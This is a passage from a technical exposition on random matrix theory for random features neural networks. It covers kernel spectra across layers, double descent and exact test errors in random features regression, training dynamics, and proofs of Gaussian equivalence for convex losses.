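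$$c_2^2\,\frac pd>\mu_*^2\sqrt{\frac pn}.$$

For the absolute value function with 100 inputs and 200 features, sampling noise hides the features' common rise and fall with input length unless there are more than about 65 examples.

### Activations with no linear part

Pennington and Worah were most interested in the case μ1 = 0. In this case, if the network is as wide as the input (p = d), the features have the same limiting spectrum as the raw Gaussian data, despite the nonlinearity applied to every entry. They conjectured that this holds for any number of layers.

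Their evidence came from simulations with a family of piecewise linear activations that runs from the identity through ReLU to the absolute value, all shifted and scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. They measured the distance between the eigenvalue histogram and the one-layer prediction. After one layer, the distance shrank towards zero with growing width for every activation. After ten layers, it shrank towards zero only for the absolute value and levelled off for the others.

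They also suggested that such activations might speed up training, because very uneven eigenvalues slow down gradient descent. Batch normalization, a standard remedy, rescales each feature to variance 1, which fixes the average eigenvalue but not the spread around it. An activation with μ1 = 0 would control the whole spectrum, at least early in training. Pennington and Worah did not train any networks to test this.

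Benigni and Péché proved the conjecture about the spectrum for bounded analytic activations and any fixed number of layers. The result does not extend to networks whose depth grows with their width.

A later theorem makes the property look less attractive. Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that when μ1 = 0, the limiting spectrum of every layer is a Marchenko–Pastur law whatever the spectrum of the data. Gaussian data with independent entries keeps its spectrum only because that spectrum is already Marchenko–Pastur. If the data had strong and weak directions, the first layer would remove that difference. This fits Liao and Couillet's finding that the absolute value function cannot separate classes that differ only in their means.

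### Layer after layer

Fan and Wang's theorem covers networks of any fixed depth in which every width grows in proportion to n. Any two training inputs must be nearly orthogonal and all must have nearly the same length, but their entries need not be independent. After one random layer, the features of different examples are again nearly orthogonal, so the one-layer argument applies again with the features as the data.

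Let K_ℓ be the Gram matrix of layer ℓ divided by the layer's width p_ℓ, with the activation scaled so that μ1² + μ*² = 1. To get the spectrum of K_ℓ from that of K_{ℓ−1}, one replaces each eigenvalue x with μ1²x + μ*² and then applies the Marchenko–Pastur equation, with p_ℓ in the role of the sample size. In the limit of infinite width, the second step has no effect, so a linear activation leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. When the ratio of width to number of data points is finite, each layer's random weights add noise.

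The average eigenvalue stays at 1 throughout, and the recursion gives a simple rule for the variance v_ℓ of the eigenvalues:

$$v_\ell=\mu_1^4\,v_{\ell-1}+\frac{n}{p_\ell}.$$

The table shows the result for Gaussian data with n, d and every width equal, where the variance starts at 1.

| Activation (scaled) | μ1² | After 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
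| ReLU | 0.73 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| tanh | 0.93 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Identity | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 |

A nonlinearity limits the spread because each layer replaces part of the variation it receives with noise that is equal in all directions. Fan and Wang assume a twice-differentiable activation, which excludes ReLU and the absolute value. *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (Schröder, Cui and colleagues, 2023) proves the same step for any activation with a bounded slope and mean zero.

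Fan and Wang compared the theory with a five-layer arctan network with 6,000 units per layer and 3,000 Gaussian inputs, and the histograms agreed closely. The agreement was also close for 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, after Fan and Wang removed the ten leading principal components. They did this because photographs share strong overall patterns and are far from orthogonal. For the original images, the Gram matrix of the last layer still matched the theory.

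The spectrum of the neural tangent kernel did not match the theory on the original images. This kernel is the Gram matrix of the network's gradients with respect to all its weights, and its eigenvalues set the speed at which gradient descent fits each pattern in the labels. In theory, its limiting spectrum is that of a weighted sum of all the layers' Gram matrices and the identity. The identity term keeps every eigenvalue away from zero. With one hidden layer, its coefficient is the variance of σ′, which also produces the small eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix. Training changes both kernels and adds a few large eigenvalues. The theory assumes random weights, so it does not describe these changes.

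### Deep random features

Schröder and colleagues studied networks in which all the hidden layers are frozen at random values and only the output weights are trained. Their theorem approximates the full inverse matrix, which is needed to calculate the test error, rather than just its trace.

They also gave a recursion for the population covariance of each layer's features:

$$\Sigma_{\ell}\approx\mu_{1,\ell}^2\,F_{\ell}\,\Sigma_{\ell-1}F_{\ell}^\top+\mu_{*,\ell}^2\,I ,$$

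where F_ℓ contains the layer's weights, scaled so that its rows have length about 1, and Σ₀ is the covariance of the data. The coefficients carry a layer index because they depend on the variance of the numbers that enter σ, which changes from layer to layer. The derivation is heuristic, unlike the theorem for the Gram matrix, but the two are consistent and the predicted spectra match simulations.

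For two layers and white data, the recursion gives

$$\Sigma_2\approx\mu_{1,2}^2\mu_{1,1}^2\,F_2F_1F_1^\top F_2^\top+\mu_{1,2}^2\mu_{*,1}^2\,F_2F_2^\top+\mu_{*,2}^2\,I .$$

The first term is the signal, a linear function of the input. The second is the first layer's noise, which no longer has equal variance in all directions because the second layer's weights have mixed it. The third is new noise from the second layer. So the deep network has the same covariance as a linear network that adds fresh noise at every layer.

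In a network with five tanh layers, each as wide as the input, the spectrum widened with depth and the density of small eigenvalues increased. This is partly because tanh shrinks its inputs. Inputs with variance 1 produce outputs with variance 0.39, so the second layer receives smaller numbers, for which tanh is closer to linear, and μ*² falls from 0.027 to 0.007. Since μ*² is the lower limit of the population spectrum, each new layer lets some eigenvalues move closer to zero.

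Schröder and colleagues proved that replacing the features with Gaussian features leaves the test error of ridge regression unchanged when a network with the same frozen layers generates the labels. They conjectured the same for other targets and convex losses, and simulations of regression and classification with 1,000 inputs agreed with the resulting formulas.

They also interpret depth as a form of implicit regularization. The test error of these models can peak twice as the number of examples n grows. The first peak is at n = d, where the signal part of the features can just fit the training data. Noise in the features lowers this peak, much as a ridge penalty would. The second is at n = p, where the noise part itself fits the data, and more noise raises this peak. The activation determines whether depth adds or removes noise. In their experiments with one to six layers, each four times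 as wide as the input, deeper tanh networks had a higher first peak and a lower second one. With a linear function of slope 1.1, clipped at ±2.2, depth instead lowered the first peak and raised the second. The slope slightly enlarges the function's inputs, so each further layer clips more of them and adds more noise.

In the tanh network, the noise variance per feature drops from 0.027 in the first layer to 0.023 in the second, but its share of the total variance rises from 7% to 10%. The drop in noise may therefore not fully explain the higher first peak.

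### Heavy tails, complex numbers and single eigenvalues

All these results rely on weights with light tails. Trained networks often have strongly correlated weights, and some theorists model these with heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few entries are very large. *Global law of conjugate kernel random matrices with heavy-tailed weights* (Guionnet and Piccolo, 2025) studies light-tailed data with heavy-tailed weights and with sparse weights, which have only a few nonzero entries per row. If two features both put a large weight on the same input coordinate, they share a term that does not vanish as d grows. Their correlation is then far above the usual 1/√d, and the higher-degree terms of σ no longer reduce to independent noise.

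Guionnet and Piccolo proved that a limiting spectrum still exists for bounded, smooth, odd activations, and that it differs from the light-tailed one. They computed its moments but found no counterpart to the quartic equation. In their simulations with arctan, the eigenvalues spread more widely as the tails of the weights got heavier.

The linear-plus-noise picture extends to complex-valued networks, but with a second linear term. A complex activation can respond to both its input and the input's complex conjugate, so the Gaussian equivalent includes a term for each. *Complex Product Random Matrices with Conjugate Mixing* (Kanazawa, 2026) derives a degree-six equation for the spectrum of this equivalent. The equation reduces to the quartic when one of the two terms vanishes, or when the data or the weights are real up to a common rotation in the complex plane. The derivation assumes that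 certain averages converge to fixed values as the matrices grow, and numerical spectra agree closely with its result.

For real features with light tails, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) proved in *Anisotropic local law for non-separable sample covariance matrices* that the Marchenko–Pastur prediction holds down to scales barely larger than the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, and that it holds for the inverse matrix in every direction. The result covers one-layer random features. It implies that each eigenvalue lies close to its predicted position, whereas a limiting histogram allows a small fraction to lie elsewhere. Fan and colleagues describe the result as a strong form of Gaussian equivalence.

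The theorem mainly requires that squared lengths and similar quadratic functions of the feature vector stay close to their averages. Matching the covariance is not enough. For example, if one multiplies an entire Gaussian vector with identity covariance by a single random number whose square averages 1, the covariance is still the identity, but the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix need not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Nobody has yet verified the theorem's conditions for networks with many layers.

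## The exact test error of random features regression

By 2019, theorists knew the eigenvalues of random networks but had no formula for their test error, which was more puzzling. Deep networks often have far more parameters than training examples, and Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2016 that they can fit completely random labels. Yet these networks predict well on new data, often better than smaller ones, although according to textbook statistics a model that can fit random labels should predict badly.

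Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described the pattern in 2019 and named it double descent. As a model grows, its test error first follows the U-shaped curve of the textbooks, falling and then rising to a peak at the interpolation threshold. Past the threshold, the error falls again, often below its first minimum. They found this pattern in random forests, random features models and neural networks.

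Linear regression reproduces only part of it. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and the labels are β·x plus noise of variance τ², with ‖β‖² = r². Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, derive the error of the ridgeless fit:

$$\frac{\tau^2}{n/d-1}\ \ (n>d),\qquad r^2\Big(1-\frac nd\Big)+\tau^2\,\frac{n/d}{1-n/d}\ \ (n<d).$$

Test error here means the mean squared distance from the noiseless target. For r² = 1, τ² = 0.2 and fixed n, the error is 0.2 at d = n/2, infinite at d = n and 0.7 at d = 2n. As d grows further, it approaches 1, the error of a model that always predicts zero.

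Linear regression has a peak in test error, but its best models are small. Mei and Montanari point out another difference from neural networks. In linear regression, a ridge penalty of the right size always beats no penalty, whereas large networks often do well without one. They turned to random features regression, where p is not tied to d.

### The theorem

In Mei and Montanari's setting, the inputs lie on a sphere of radius √d and the rows of F are random unit vectors. The labels are

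$$y=\beta\cdot x+g(x)+\text{noise},$$

where g is a random nonlinear function with variance ν² and no linear part. The output weights minimize the average squared training error plus λ(p/d)‖w‖². If p, n and d grow with fixed ratios while λ stays positive, the test error converges to

$$r^2\,\mathcal B+(\tau^2+\nu^2)\,\mathcal V+\nu^2 .$$

Mei and Montanari call 𝓑 the bias and 𝓥 the variance. Both depend only on p/d, n/d, μ1²/μ*² and λ/μ*². To compute 𝓑 and 𝓥, one solves two coupled equations for two unknowns and inserts the product of the solutions into ratios of polynomials. The theorem covers ReLU and most other common activations, if μ0, μ1 and μ* are all nonzero.

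The proof also had to account for the eigenvectors, which the spectrum does not describe. At about the same time, Trevor Hastie and colleagues computed the variance for λ → 0 from a Stieltjes transform. The bias involves traces of longer products, in which the inverse matrix from the ridge formula appears twice with other matrices in between.

Mei and Montanari obtained all these traces from a single function. They built a (p + n)-by-(p + n) matrix with the feature matrix in its off-diagonal blocks. To its diagonal blocks they added small multiples of the identity, FFᵀ and XXᵀ. For any such matrix A + sB,

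$$\frac{d}{ds}\log\det(A+sB)=\operatorname{Tr}\big[(A+sB)^{-1}B\big],$$

so differentiating the log-determinant with respect to the multiples gives the required traces. The log-determinant itself is an integral of the block matrix's Stieltjes transform. They found that transform by removing one feature or one example at a time, as in the derivation of the Marchenko–Pastur equation.

### A peak without label noise

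Their first simulation used ReLU, three examples per input dimension, a linear target with r² = 1 and no label noise. The penalty was 10⁻⁸, which is practically zero. The errors, averaged over 20 runs at each of several values of d, followed the predicted curve closely. The formula gives these values for the ridgeless limit:

| Width p relative to n | Test error |
|---|---|
| n/6 | 0.81 |
| n/2 | 0.62 |
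| 0.9n | 1.63 |
| n | infinite |
| 1.1n | 1.48 |
| 2n | 0.17 |
| 4n | 0.076 |
| 10n | 0.044 |
| Much larger than n | 0.028 |

This is a complete double descent curve, and its lowest point is at infinite width. The peak is surprising because linear regression with noiseless labels has no peak at d = n.

The Gaussian equivalent explains it. Mei and Montanari proved that ridge regression on the features μ0 + μ1Fx + μ*ξ, with independent noise ξ, has exactly the same limiting error. On these features, the problem is ordinary linear regression with an imperfect view of x. Even the best weights leave part of the target unexplained, because ξ blurs the input. Call the variance of this unexplained part A. It is independent of the features, so the regression cannot distinguish it from label noise. Below the interpolation threshold, the ridgeless error is

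$$\frac{A+\tau^2}{1-p/n}-\tau^2 .$$

In the simulation, A is 0.31 at p = n/2, and dividing by the denominator doubles it to 0.62. Adding features reduces A to 0.14 at p = n, but the denominator reaches zero there.

Past the threshold, the ridgeless solution behaves like a ridge fit with a positive penalty κ. If x₁, …, x_p are the population eigenvalues of the features, κ is the solution of

$$\sum_i\frac{x_i}{x_i+\kappa}=n .$$

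This condition sets the effective number of fitted directions equal to the number of examples. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, make this the basis of their account of double descent: sampling noise replaces the ridge penalty with a larger one, and the rest of the curve follows. The fit also multiplies all noise, including the unexplained part of the target, by

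$$\frac{1}{1-\frac1n\sum_i\big(\frac{x_i}{x_i+\kappa}\big)^2}.$$

Just above p = n, κ is close to zero and this factor is very large. Adding features raises κ and lowers the factor. In the simulated network at p = 2n, κ is 0.13 and the factor is 2.3. The unexplained part of the target is 0.067 and shrinkage by κ adds 0.007, so the error is 2.3 × 0.074 ≈ 0.17, as in the table.

Mei and Montanari proved that both 𝓑 and 𝓥 decrease with p above the threshold in the ridgeless limit. They also computed the scaled squared norm of the learned weights, (p/d)‖w‖², which rises until p = n and then falls towards a constant. If complexity is measured by this norm instead of by the number of parameters, it decreases as the network widens past p = n.

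They concluded that bias and variance both diverge at p = n, but this depends on how one defines bias. Their definition averages the predictor over the label noise only, so all the error in a noiseless simulation counts as bias. The textbook definition also averages over the training inputs. With that definition, the bias at the threshold is just the unexplained part, 0.14 in the example, and only the variance diverges. Rocks and Mehta (2022) confirm this for the model without an activation function in *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features*. The total test error is the same under both definitions.

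### The nonlinearity as a ridge penalty

At infinite width the formulas become much simpler. Dividing the Gram matrix by p and letting p grow gives

$$\mu_0^2\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+\mu_1^2\,\frac{XX^\top}{d}+\mu_*^2 I .$$

The similarity between a new input x and training example i is μ0² + μ1² x·xᵢ/d, without any μ*² term. Apart from the constant, which only affects the intercept, these are the two ingredients of linear ridge regression on the raw inputs. The μ*² on the diagonal takes the place of the penalty. Dividing everything by μ1², the wide network makes the same predictions as linear ridge regression that adds

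$$c=\frac{\mu_*^2+\lambda n/d}{\mu_1^2}$$

to the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d. For ReLU without an explicit penalty, c = 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36. Mei and Montanari call this effect "self-induced regularization".

The nonlinearity therefore explains how a model can fit its training data exactly without overfitting badly. In the Gaussian equivalent, a wide network has many independent noise features, each with a tiny weight. Together they fit the part of the training data that the penalized linear fit misses. On a new input, the noise features take new values, so their contributions almost cancel.

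The test error of this fit takes a few lines to compute. Let s run over the eigenvalues of XᵀX/d, with angle brackets for the average over them. The error is

$$r^2c^2\Big\langle\frac{1}{(s+c)^2}\Big\rangle+\tau^2\Big\langle\frac{s}{(s+c)^2}\Big\rangle .$$

The first term comes from shrinking the signal and the second from fitting label noise. Both averages follow from m = ⟨1/(s + c)⟩, which by the Marchenko–Pastur law satisfies

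$$c\,m^2+\Big(c+\frac nd-1\Big)m=1 .$$

At n/d = 3 and c = 0.363, m = 0.399 and −dm/dc = ⟨1/(s + c)²⟩ = 0.210, so the error is 0.028r² + 0.322τ². The first coefficient is the last entry of the table above. Linear regression without a penalty would have an error of 0.5τ², so the built-in penalty loses 2.8% of the signal but reduces the error from noise by about a third.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the noise. The best value of c for linear ridge regression is τ²/r². An explicit penalty λ can only raise c above μ*²/μ1², so it helps only if τ²/r² is larger than that. The critical signal-to-noise ratio in Mei and Montanari's theorem reduces to the same condition. If

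$$\frac{r^2}{\tau^2+\nu^2}>\frac{\mu_1^2}{\mu_*^2},$$

a very wide network does best with a vanishing penalty, whatever the value of n/d. The threshold is 2.75 for ReLU and about 13 for tanh, which has a weaker built-in penalty. The table compares the methods for ReLU with three examples per dimension and a linear target with r² = 1.

| Label noise τ² | Wide network, no penalty | Wide network, best penalty | Linear ridge, best penalty | Linear regression, no penalty |
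|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.672 | 0.449 | 0.449 | 1.000 |

For clean labels, a vanishing penalty is best only because the built-in one is already too large.

Mei and Montanari also varied width and penalty together, using ReLU with ten examples per dimension. For every fixed penalty they tried, the test error was lowest at the largest widths. When they chose the best penalty for each width, the peak disappeared and the error fell steadily as the network grew. In the theorem, λ goes to zero after d goes to infinity, so the result covers networks that almost fit the training data but not those that fit it exactly. Mei and Montanari expect exact interpolators to have the same error.

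### Only the linear part of the target

The limiting error contains ν² twice, once added to the label noise and once on its own, as an error that no choice of width or penalty removes. The network learns nothing about the nonlinear part g(x), which acts as noise on the linear part. This makes exact the earlier estimate that a quadratic target has almost no correlation with any combination of the features when p is proportional to d.

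A simulation with 100 input dimensions and 300 examples tested this with three targets. The first was x₁ with label noise of variance 0.5. The other two replaced the noise with a nonlinear term of the same variance, either (x₁² − 1)/2 or x₁x₂/√2. The three error curves were nearly identical, as the formula predicts when test error includes the label noise. The theorem assumes that g is random with no preferred direction, but these two nonlinear terms are fixed and very structured, so the result probably holds more widely.

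The infinitely wide network is a kernel method, which can in principle fit nonlinear functions. But here n is proportional to d, so there are too few examples to determine the roughly d²/2 coefficients of a general quadratic function. Higher-degree targets become learnable when n and p grow like higher powers of d.

It follows that random features do no better than a well-tuned linear model on this kind of data. By the formula for c, an infinitely wide network can only reproduce linear ridge regression with a penalty of at least μ*²/μ1². For a linear target with Gaussian noise, a more general argument covers every width. If β is Gaussian and equally likely to point in any direction, linear ridge regression with c = τ²/r² computes the average of β given the data, and no method has a lower expected squared error. The random features model treats all directions alike, so its limiting error is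 the same for every β of a given length and cannot beat that optimum.

Double descent in this model therefore shows only that a wide random features model can be better than a narrow one. A linear model with d parameters would do at least as well as either. This argument assumes that the inputs have no preferred directions. On other data, as later sections describe, the features can capture more than a linear function.

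### The linear and nonlinear peaks

The two peaks that deep random features show as n grows also occur with a single layer. They are known as the linear peak, at n = d, and the nonlinear peak, at n = p, and Stéphane d'Ascoli, Levent Sagun and Giulio Biroli analysed them in 2020. Bodin and Macris (2021) point out in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents* that Mei and Montanari's formulas already contained both peaks, though Mei and Montanari's paper did not discuss the linear one. The two tend to appear together only if μ1 is much larger than μ*.

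The built-in penalty explains this condition. At n = d, some eigenvalues of XᵀX/d are close to zero, so linear regression would give the corresponding directions very large coefficients. The penalty prevents this by adding c to each eigenvalue. The table shows the coefficient of τ² in the test error of an infinitely wide network without an explicit penalty.

| Activation | c | n = d/2 | n = d | n = 3d |
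|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 1.00 | infinite | 0.50 |
| tanh | 0.07 | 0.64 | 1.38 | 0.45 |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

With tanh the peak is clear, while with ReLU it is a low hump.

Rocks and Mehta trace the nonlinear peak to small eigenvalues by comparing networks with and without an activation function. Without one, the d inputs limit what the network can fit, so the test error has no peak at p = n if n is larger than d. For p ≥ d, the noise adds τ²d/(n − d) to the test error, the same as in linear regression on the raw inputs. A nonlinear activation gives the feature matrix full rank. At p = n, its smallest singular values are then close to zero, as is typical of a square random matrix. According to Rocks and Mehta, the nonlinearity creates the small eigenvalues responsible for this peak while regularizing those responsible for the peak at n = d.

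The new eigenvalues come from the tail of small eigenvalues of the population covariance. In the network with 100 inputs and 200 ReLU features, the variance along some of the tail's directions is much smaller in a training set of 200 examples than its population value of 0.091, and the fit gives those directions large weights.

Rocks and Mehta's linear model has a third transition at p = d when n is larger than both. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue of ZᵀZ also goes to zero there, but the test error does not diverge. The small eigenvalue comes from F, which transforms the training and test inputs in the same way, so the sample variance in that direction is not an underestimate.

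The test error can also peak at n = p when the data are not isotropic. In *A random matrix analysis of random Fourier features*, Liao, Couillet and Mahoney derived the training and test errors for Rahimi and Recht's cosine and sine features from the kernel matrices of the actual data set, assuming almost nothing about its distribution. Each random frequency gives two features, and they proved that the test error peaks when there are half as many frequencies as examples, which makes the number of features equal to n. Their formulas matched experiments on real data, including 1,000 images of handwritten 3s and 7s.

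### Eigenvalues and training time

So far the weights have been the exact solution of a regression. In practice one often trains them by gradient descent, and the eigenvalues then determine the order in which the network learns. With very small steps, the weights follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac1n Z^\top(y-Zw).$$

Along an eigenvector of ZᵀZ/n with eigenvalue s, a network that starts from zero has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of the label pattern by time t, so fitting that direction takes a time of about 1/s. In the ReLU network with 100 inputs and 200 features, and with enough data for the sample eigenvalues to match the population ones, the strongest linear direction has s = 1.55 and takes about 0.6 time units to fit. The tail directions have s = 0.091 and take about 11. When p is close to n, the smallest sample eigenvalues are almost zero, so fitting their directions takes far longer.

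Stopping at time t therefore has roughly the effect of a ridge penalty of 1/t. Both leave the directions with small eigenvalues mostly unfitted.

Bodin and Macris calculated the test error at every moment of training. Their derivation assumes Gaussian equivalence and the convergence of certain random averages, and simulations agree with the results. For ReLU's coefficients and three examples per dimension, the nonlinear peak, at p = n, is absent early in training. The test error at p = n reaches a minimum between times 1 and 10, and the peak grows afterwards, so stopping in that interval gives a lower error than training to the end. The linear peak seems to appear earlier than the nonlinear one. That would be consistent with the eigenvalues, because the nonlinearity keeps the ones that cause the linear peak away from zero.

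In networks much wider than n, the test error falls in two steps separated by a long plateau, while the training error falls in one. The second drop in test error can come long after the training error has stopped changing. Bodin and Macris compare this to grokking, in which a network suddenly generalizes long after it has fitted its training data, but note that the two are not the same.

The output weights start at random values in these calculations, and these initial values probably cause the second step. When p exceeds n, the training data do not constrain p − n directions in weight space, so only the ridge penalty shrinks the initial weights there, at a rate proportional to λ. Those weights do not change the training error, but they add noise to predictions on new data until the penalty removes them.

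With larger noise and p = 2n, the test error can also have a long bump during training, where it rises before falling again. Experiments with deep networks had shown a similar double descent over training time. In both cases the second descent takes many times longer than the first.

The test error can rise during training even without label noise. Bordelon and Pehlevan studied features that are random projections of the input with no activation function, trained on noiseless labels. When p = n and both are smaller than d, the test error grows like √t without limit, even though the training error keeps falling. In noiseless linear regression on the raw inputs, the test error can only decrease. They attribute the difference to the matrix that drives the error towards zero. In linear regression this matrix is the sample covariance, which is symmetric, but with random projections it is the product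 of the sample covariance and FᵀF, which is not symmetric.

The eventual size of the error also fits the account of the peak given above. For p < n, it is

$$r^2\,\frac{1-p/d}{1-p/n}.$$

The numerator is the part of the target outside the p projected directions, and the denominator amplifies it as if it were label noise.

Bodin and Macris (2022), in *Gradient Flow in the Gaussian Covariate Model*, extended the calculation to any model whose features and target are linear functions of one Gaussian vector. The Gaussian equivalent of a random features model is one example. By choosing covariances with several groups of eigenvalues, they could produce any number of descents in the test error, over model size or training time. Their predictions also matched the learning curves of gradient descent on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, although those images are not Gaussian.

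## From a conjecture to a theorem for general losses

All the exact errors so far are for squared loss, where ridge regression has an explicit solution and random matrix theory can be used to compute them. Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette extended this approach to prove that the Gaussian equivalent gives the right test error for ridge regression with any activation function and any labels, provided that the norms of the training and test feature matrices stay bounded on average.

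Classifiers usually minimize a different loss. For a label y = ±1 and a prediction f, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−yf)) and the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − yf). Neither leads to an explicit solution. If zᵢ is the feature vector of example i, the logistic loss with a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² is smallest when

$$w=\frac1\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{y_i}{1+e^{\,y_i\,w\cdot z_i}}\,z_i ,$$

where w appears on both sides. How much each example counts depends on how well the solution already fits it, so the errors are no longer simple functions of the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the feature matrix.

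### Test errors from the replica method

By 2020, several groups had conjectured that Gaussian equivalence holds for such losses too. Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, used the conjecture to compute test errors for any convex loss with a ridge penalty. Their inputs x are Gaussian, and the label depends on x·β for some unit vector β. For classification, the label is the sign of x·β.

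Their tool, the replica method, comes from statistical physics. It replaces the minimization of the training objective L(w) with an integral over all possible weights,

$$C_T=\int e^{-L(w)/T}\,dw .$$

As the "temperature" T goes to zero, −T log C_T approaches the minimum of L. The method needs the average of log C_T over random training sets, which is hard to compute directly, so it first computes the average of C_T^r for whole numbers r. This is an integral over r copies ("replicas") of the network, all fitted to the same data. Since the examples are independent, it requires only the joint distribution of the r copies' predictions on one random example. The last step extends the formula to r → 0, where (C_T^r − 1)/r becomes log C_T. Nobody has a general justification for that step, though mathematicians have proved many of the method's predictions by other means.

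Gerace and colleagues assumed that the r predictions and x·β are jointly Gaussian. This holds under their balance condition, which roughly requires that the weights not line up with the entries of F in an unusual way. They did not prove that trained weights satisfy the condition, and relied on agreement with simulations. The resulting formula is the same as for the Gaussian equivalent.

In the limit, the error depends on the p trained weights only through two numbers. For an activation with mean zero, these are the variance of the prediction and its covariance with x·β:

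$$Q=\mu_1^2\|F^\top w\|^2+\mu_*^2\|w\|^2,\qquad M=\mu_1\,\beta\cdot F^\top w .$$

Two Gaussian variables with correlation c have opposite signs with probability arccos(c)/π, so the classification error is arccos(M/√Q)/π. Gerace and colleagues obtained Q and M by solving a small set of equations. The loss appears in these equations only inside a one-dimensional minimization.

For very wide networks with sign activation, three examples per input dimension and the best penalty, the formula gives an error of about 16% with logistic loss and 17% with squared loss. An error of 16% corresponds to a correlation of 0.88 between the prediction and x·β.

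The logistic loss also produces double descent, but its peak occurs where the training data become linearly separable, not at p = n. This is because a network only has to put every example on the correct side of the decision boundary to bring the loss close to zero. If n is much smaller than d, the features behave like independent noise and the threshold is p = n/2, a classical result of Thomas Cover's. With more examples per dimension, the features are more correlated, so the data are easier to separate and the threshold is lower.

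The formula also applies to matrices F that are not Gaussian, and it depends on F only through the spectrum of FFᵀ. Gerace and colleagues found that random projections with orthogonal directions always gave lower errors than Gaussian ones in their calculations. Simulations with d = 256 and two deterministic orthogonal matrices, the Hadamard and discrete cosine transforms, matched the predicted curves.

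Oussama Dhifallah and Yue Lu soon proved the replica predictions for the Gaussian equivalent, which left the equivalence itself to prove.

### The theorem of Hu and Lu

Hu and Lu proved it later in 2020 under the following assumptions:

- The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the label is a function of x·β for a fixed β of length 1.
- As in their result on the feature covariance, F is Gaussian and the activation function is odd with three bounded derivatives.
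- The loss is convex and smooth in the prediction. Squared and logistic loss both qualify.
- The penalty is a smooth function added up over the weights, and its curvature is always at least some positive constant ("strongly convex"). A ridge penalty with fixed λ > 0 qualifies.
- The numbers d, p and n grow in proportion.

Under these assumptions, the training error on the real features converges to a limit if and only if the training error of the Gaussian equivalent converges to the same limit. The difference between the two errors shrinks like 1/√p, up to logarithmic factors. The test errors also have the same limit under one more assumption about the Gaussian model, described below.

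They simulated ridge regression with ReLU features and classification with tanh features and logistic loss. Both simulations used input dimension d = 200 and n = 600 examples, varied p, and averaged over 100 trials. In both, the training and test errors for the real features were very close to those for the Gaussian equivalent and to the theoretical curves. Their theorem does not cover the ReLU simulation, because ReLU is not odd and has a kink.

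### Swapping one example at a time

In work on data from generative models, Sebastian Goldt and colleagues had already shown that the prediction w·σ(Fx) is approximately Gaussian for typical fixed weights w. This does not settle the question for trained weights, which depend on the training examples.

The trained network's predictions on its own training examples are not Gaussian. Hu and Lu plotted histograms of them for a tanh network with logistic loss, d = 600, p = 900 and n = 1,800. The histograms differed visibly from a bell curve, and the difference grew as the penalty became smaller. A proof therefore cannot treat these predictions as Gaussian.

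Hu and Lu used a method that Jarl Lindeberg introduced a century ago in his proof of the central limit theorem. They start with the training set of real features and replace the examples with Gaussian ones, one at a time, retraining after each replacement. After n replacements, all the features are Gaussian. If each replacement changes the expected training error by much less than 1/n, the total change goes to zero as n grows.

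A crude bound is not enough, because a single example contributes about 1/n to the average training error and n such contributions could add up. To do better, Hu and Lu compared each pair of neighbouring problems with a third one, in which the example is left out altogether. Let u be the prediction of the network trained without the example. Adding the example back raises the minimum of the total training objective by approximately

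$$\min_z\Big\{\ell(z,y)+\frac{(z-u)^2}{2\gamma}\Big\}.$$

Here ℓ is the loss and z is the new prediction on this example. The second term is the small increase in the penalty and the loss on the other examples when the prediction moves from u to z. A larger γ makes this increase smaller. We have γ = r·H⁻¹r, where r is the example's feature vector and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the objective without the example. The same one-dimensional minimization appears in the replica equations.

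For example, suppose the loss is logistic, the label is +1 and γ = 5. If the network trained without the example predicts −1, adding the example moves the prediction to 0.68. If it already predicts 2, the prediction moves only to 2.41. Training moves badly classified examples much further than well classified ones, which is why the fitted values are not Gaussian even when u is.

Adding one example moves w by only about 1/√p of its length. The movement is in a direction that matters for this example, so the prediction on it can change by order 1, but the prediction on an unrelated input changes by only about 1/√p.

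The comparison between real and Gaussian features then comes down to γ and u. The number γ combines contributions from many features and is close to its average, which is nearly the same for both kinds of features because their covariances agree. This leaves two numbers, u and x·β, the second of which determines the label. The leave-one-out network was trained without the example, so its weights are independent of the example's features, and a central limit theorem for fixed weights is enough. Replacing one example therefore changes the expected training error by at most about p^(−3/2), up to logarithmic factors. Since n is proportional to p, all n replacements together change it by at most about 1/√p, up to the same factors.

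### When a prediction is Gaussian

A sum of many small independent terms is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The prediction w·σ(Fx) is a sum of p terms, but the features are correlated, and some terms may not be small.

Hu and Lu handled the correlations with Stein's method. It starts from the fact that a variable u is standard Gaussian exactly when E[ψ′(u)] = E[uψ(u)] for every well-behaved function ψ. For a prediction scaled to variance 1, the right-hand side splits into p terms, one for each feature. In each term, the other features depend on the chosen one only through correlations of about 1/√d, so a Taylor expansion separates their influence. The main parts add up to E[ψ′(u)], and the remainder is small if no weight is large. For weights with ‖w‖ of order 1, the distance from a Gaussian is at most about

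$$\max_i|w_i|+\frac1{\sqrt p},$$

again up to constants and logarithmic factors. The bound also requires the rows of F to be nearly perpendicular to one another and to β.

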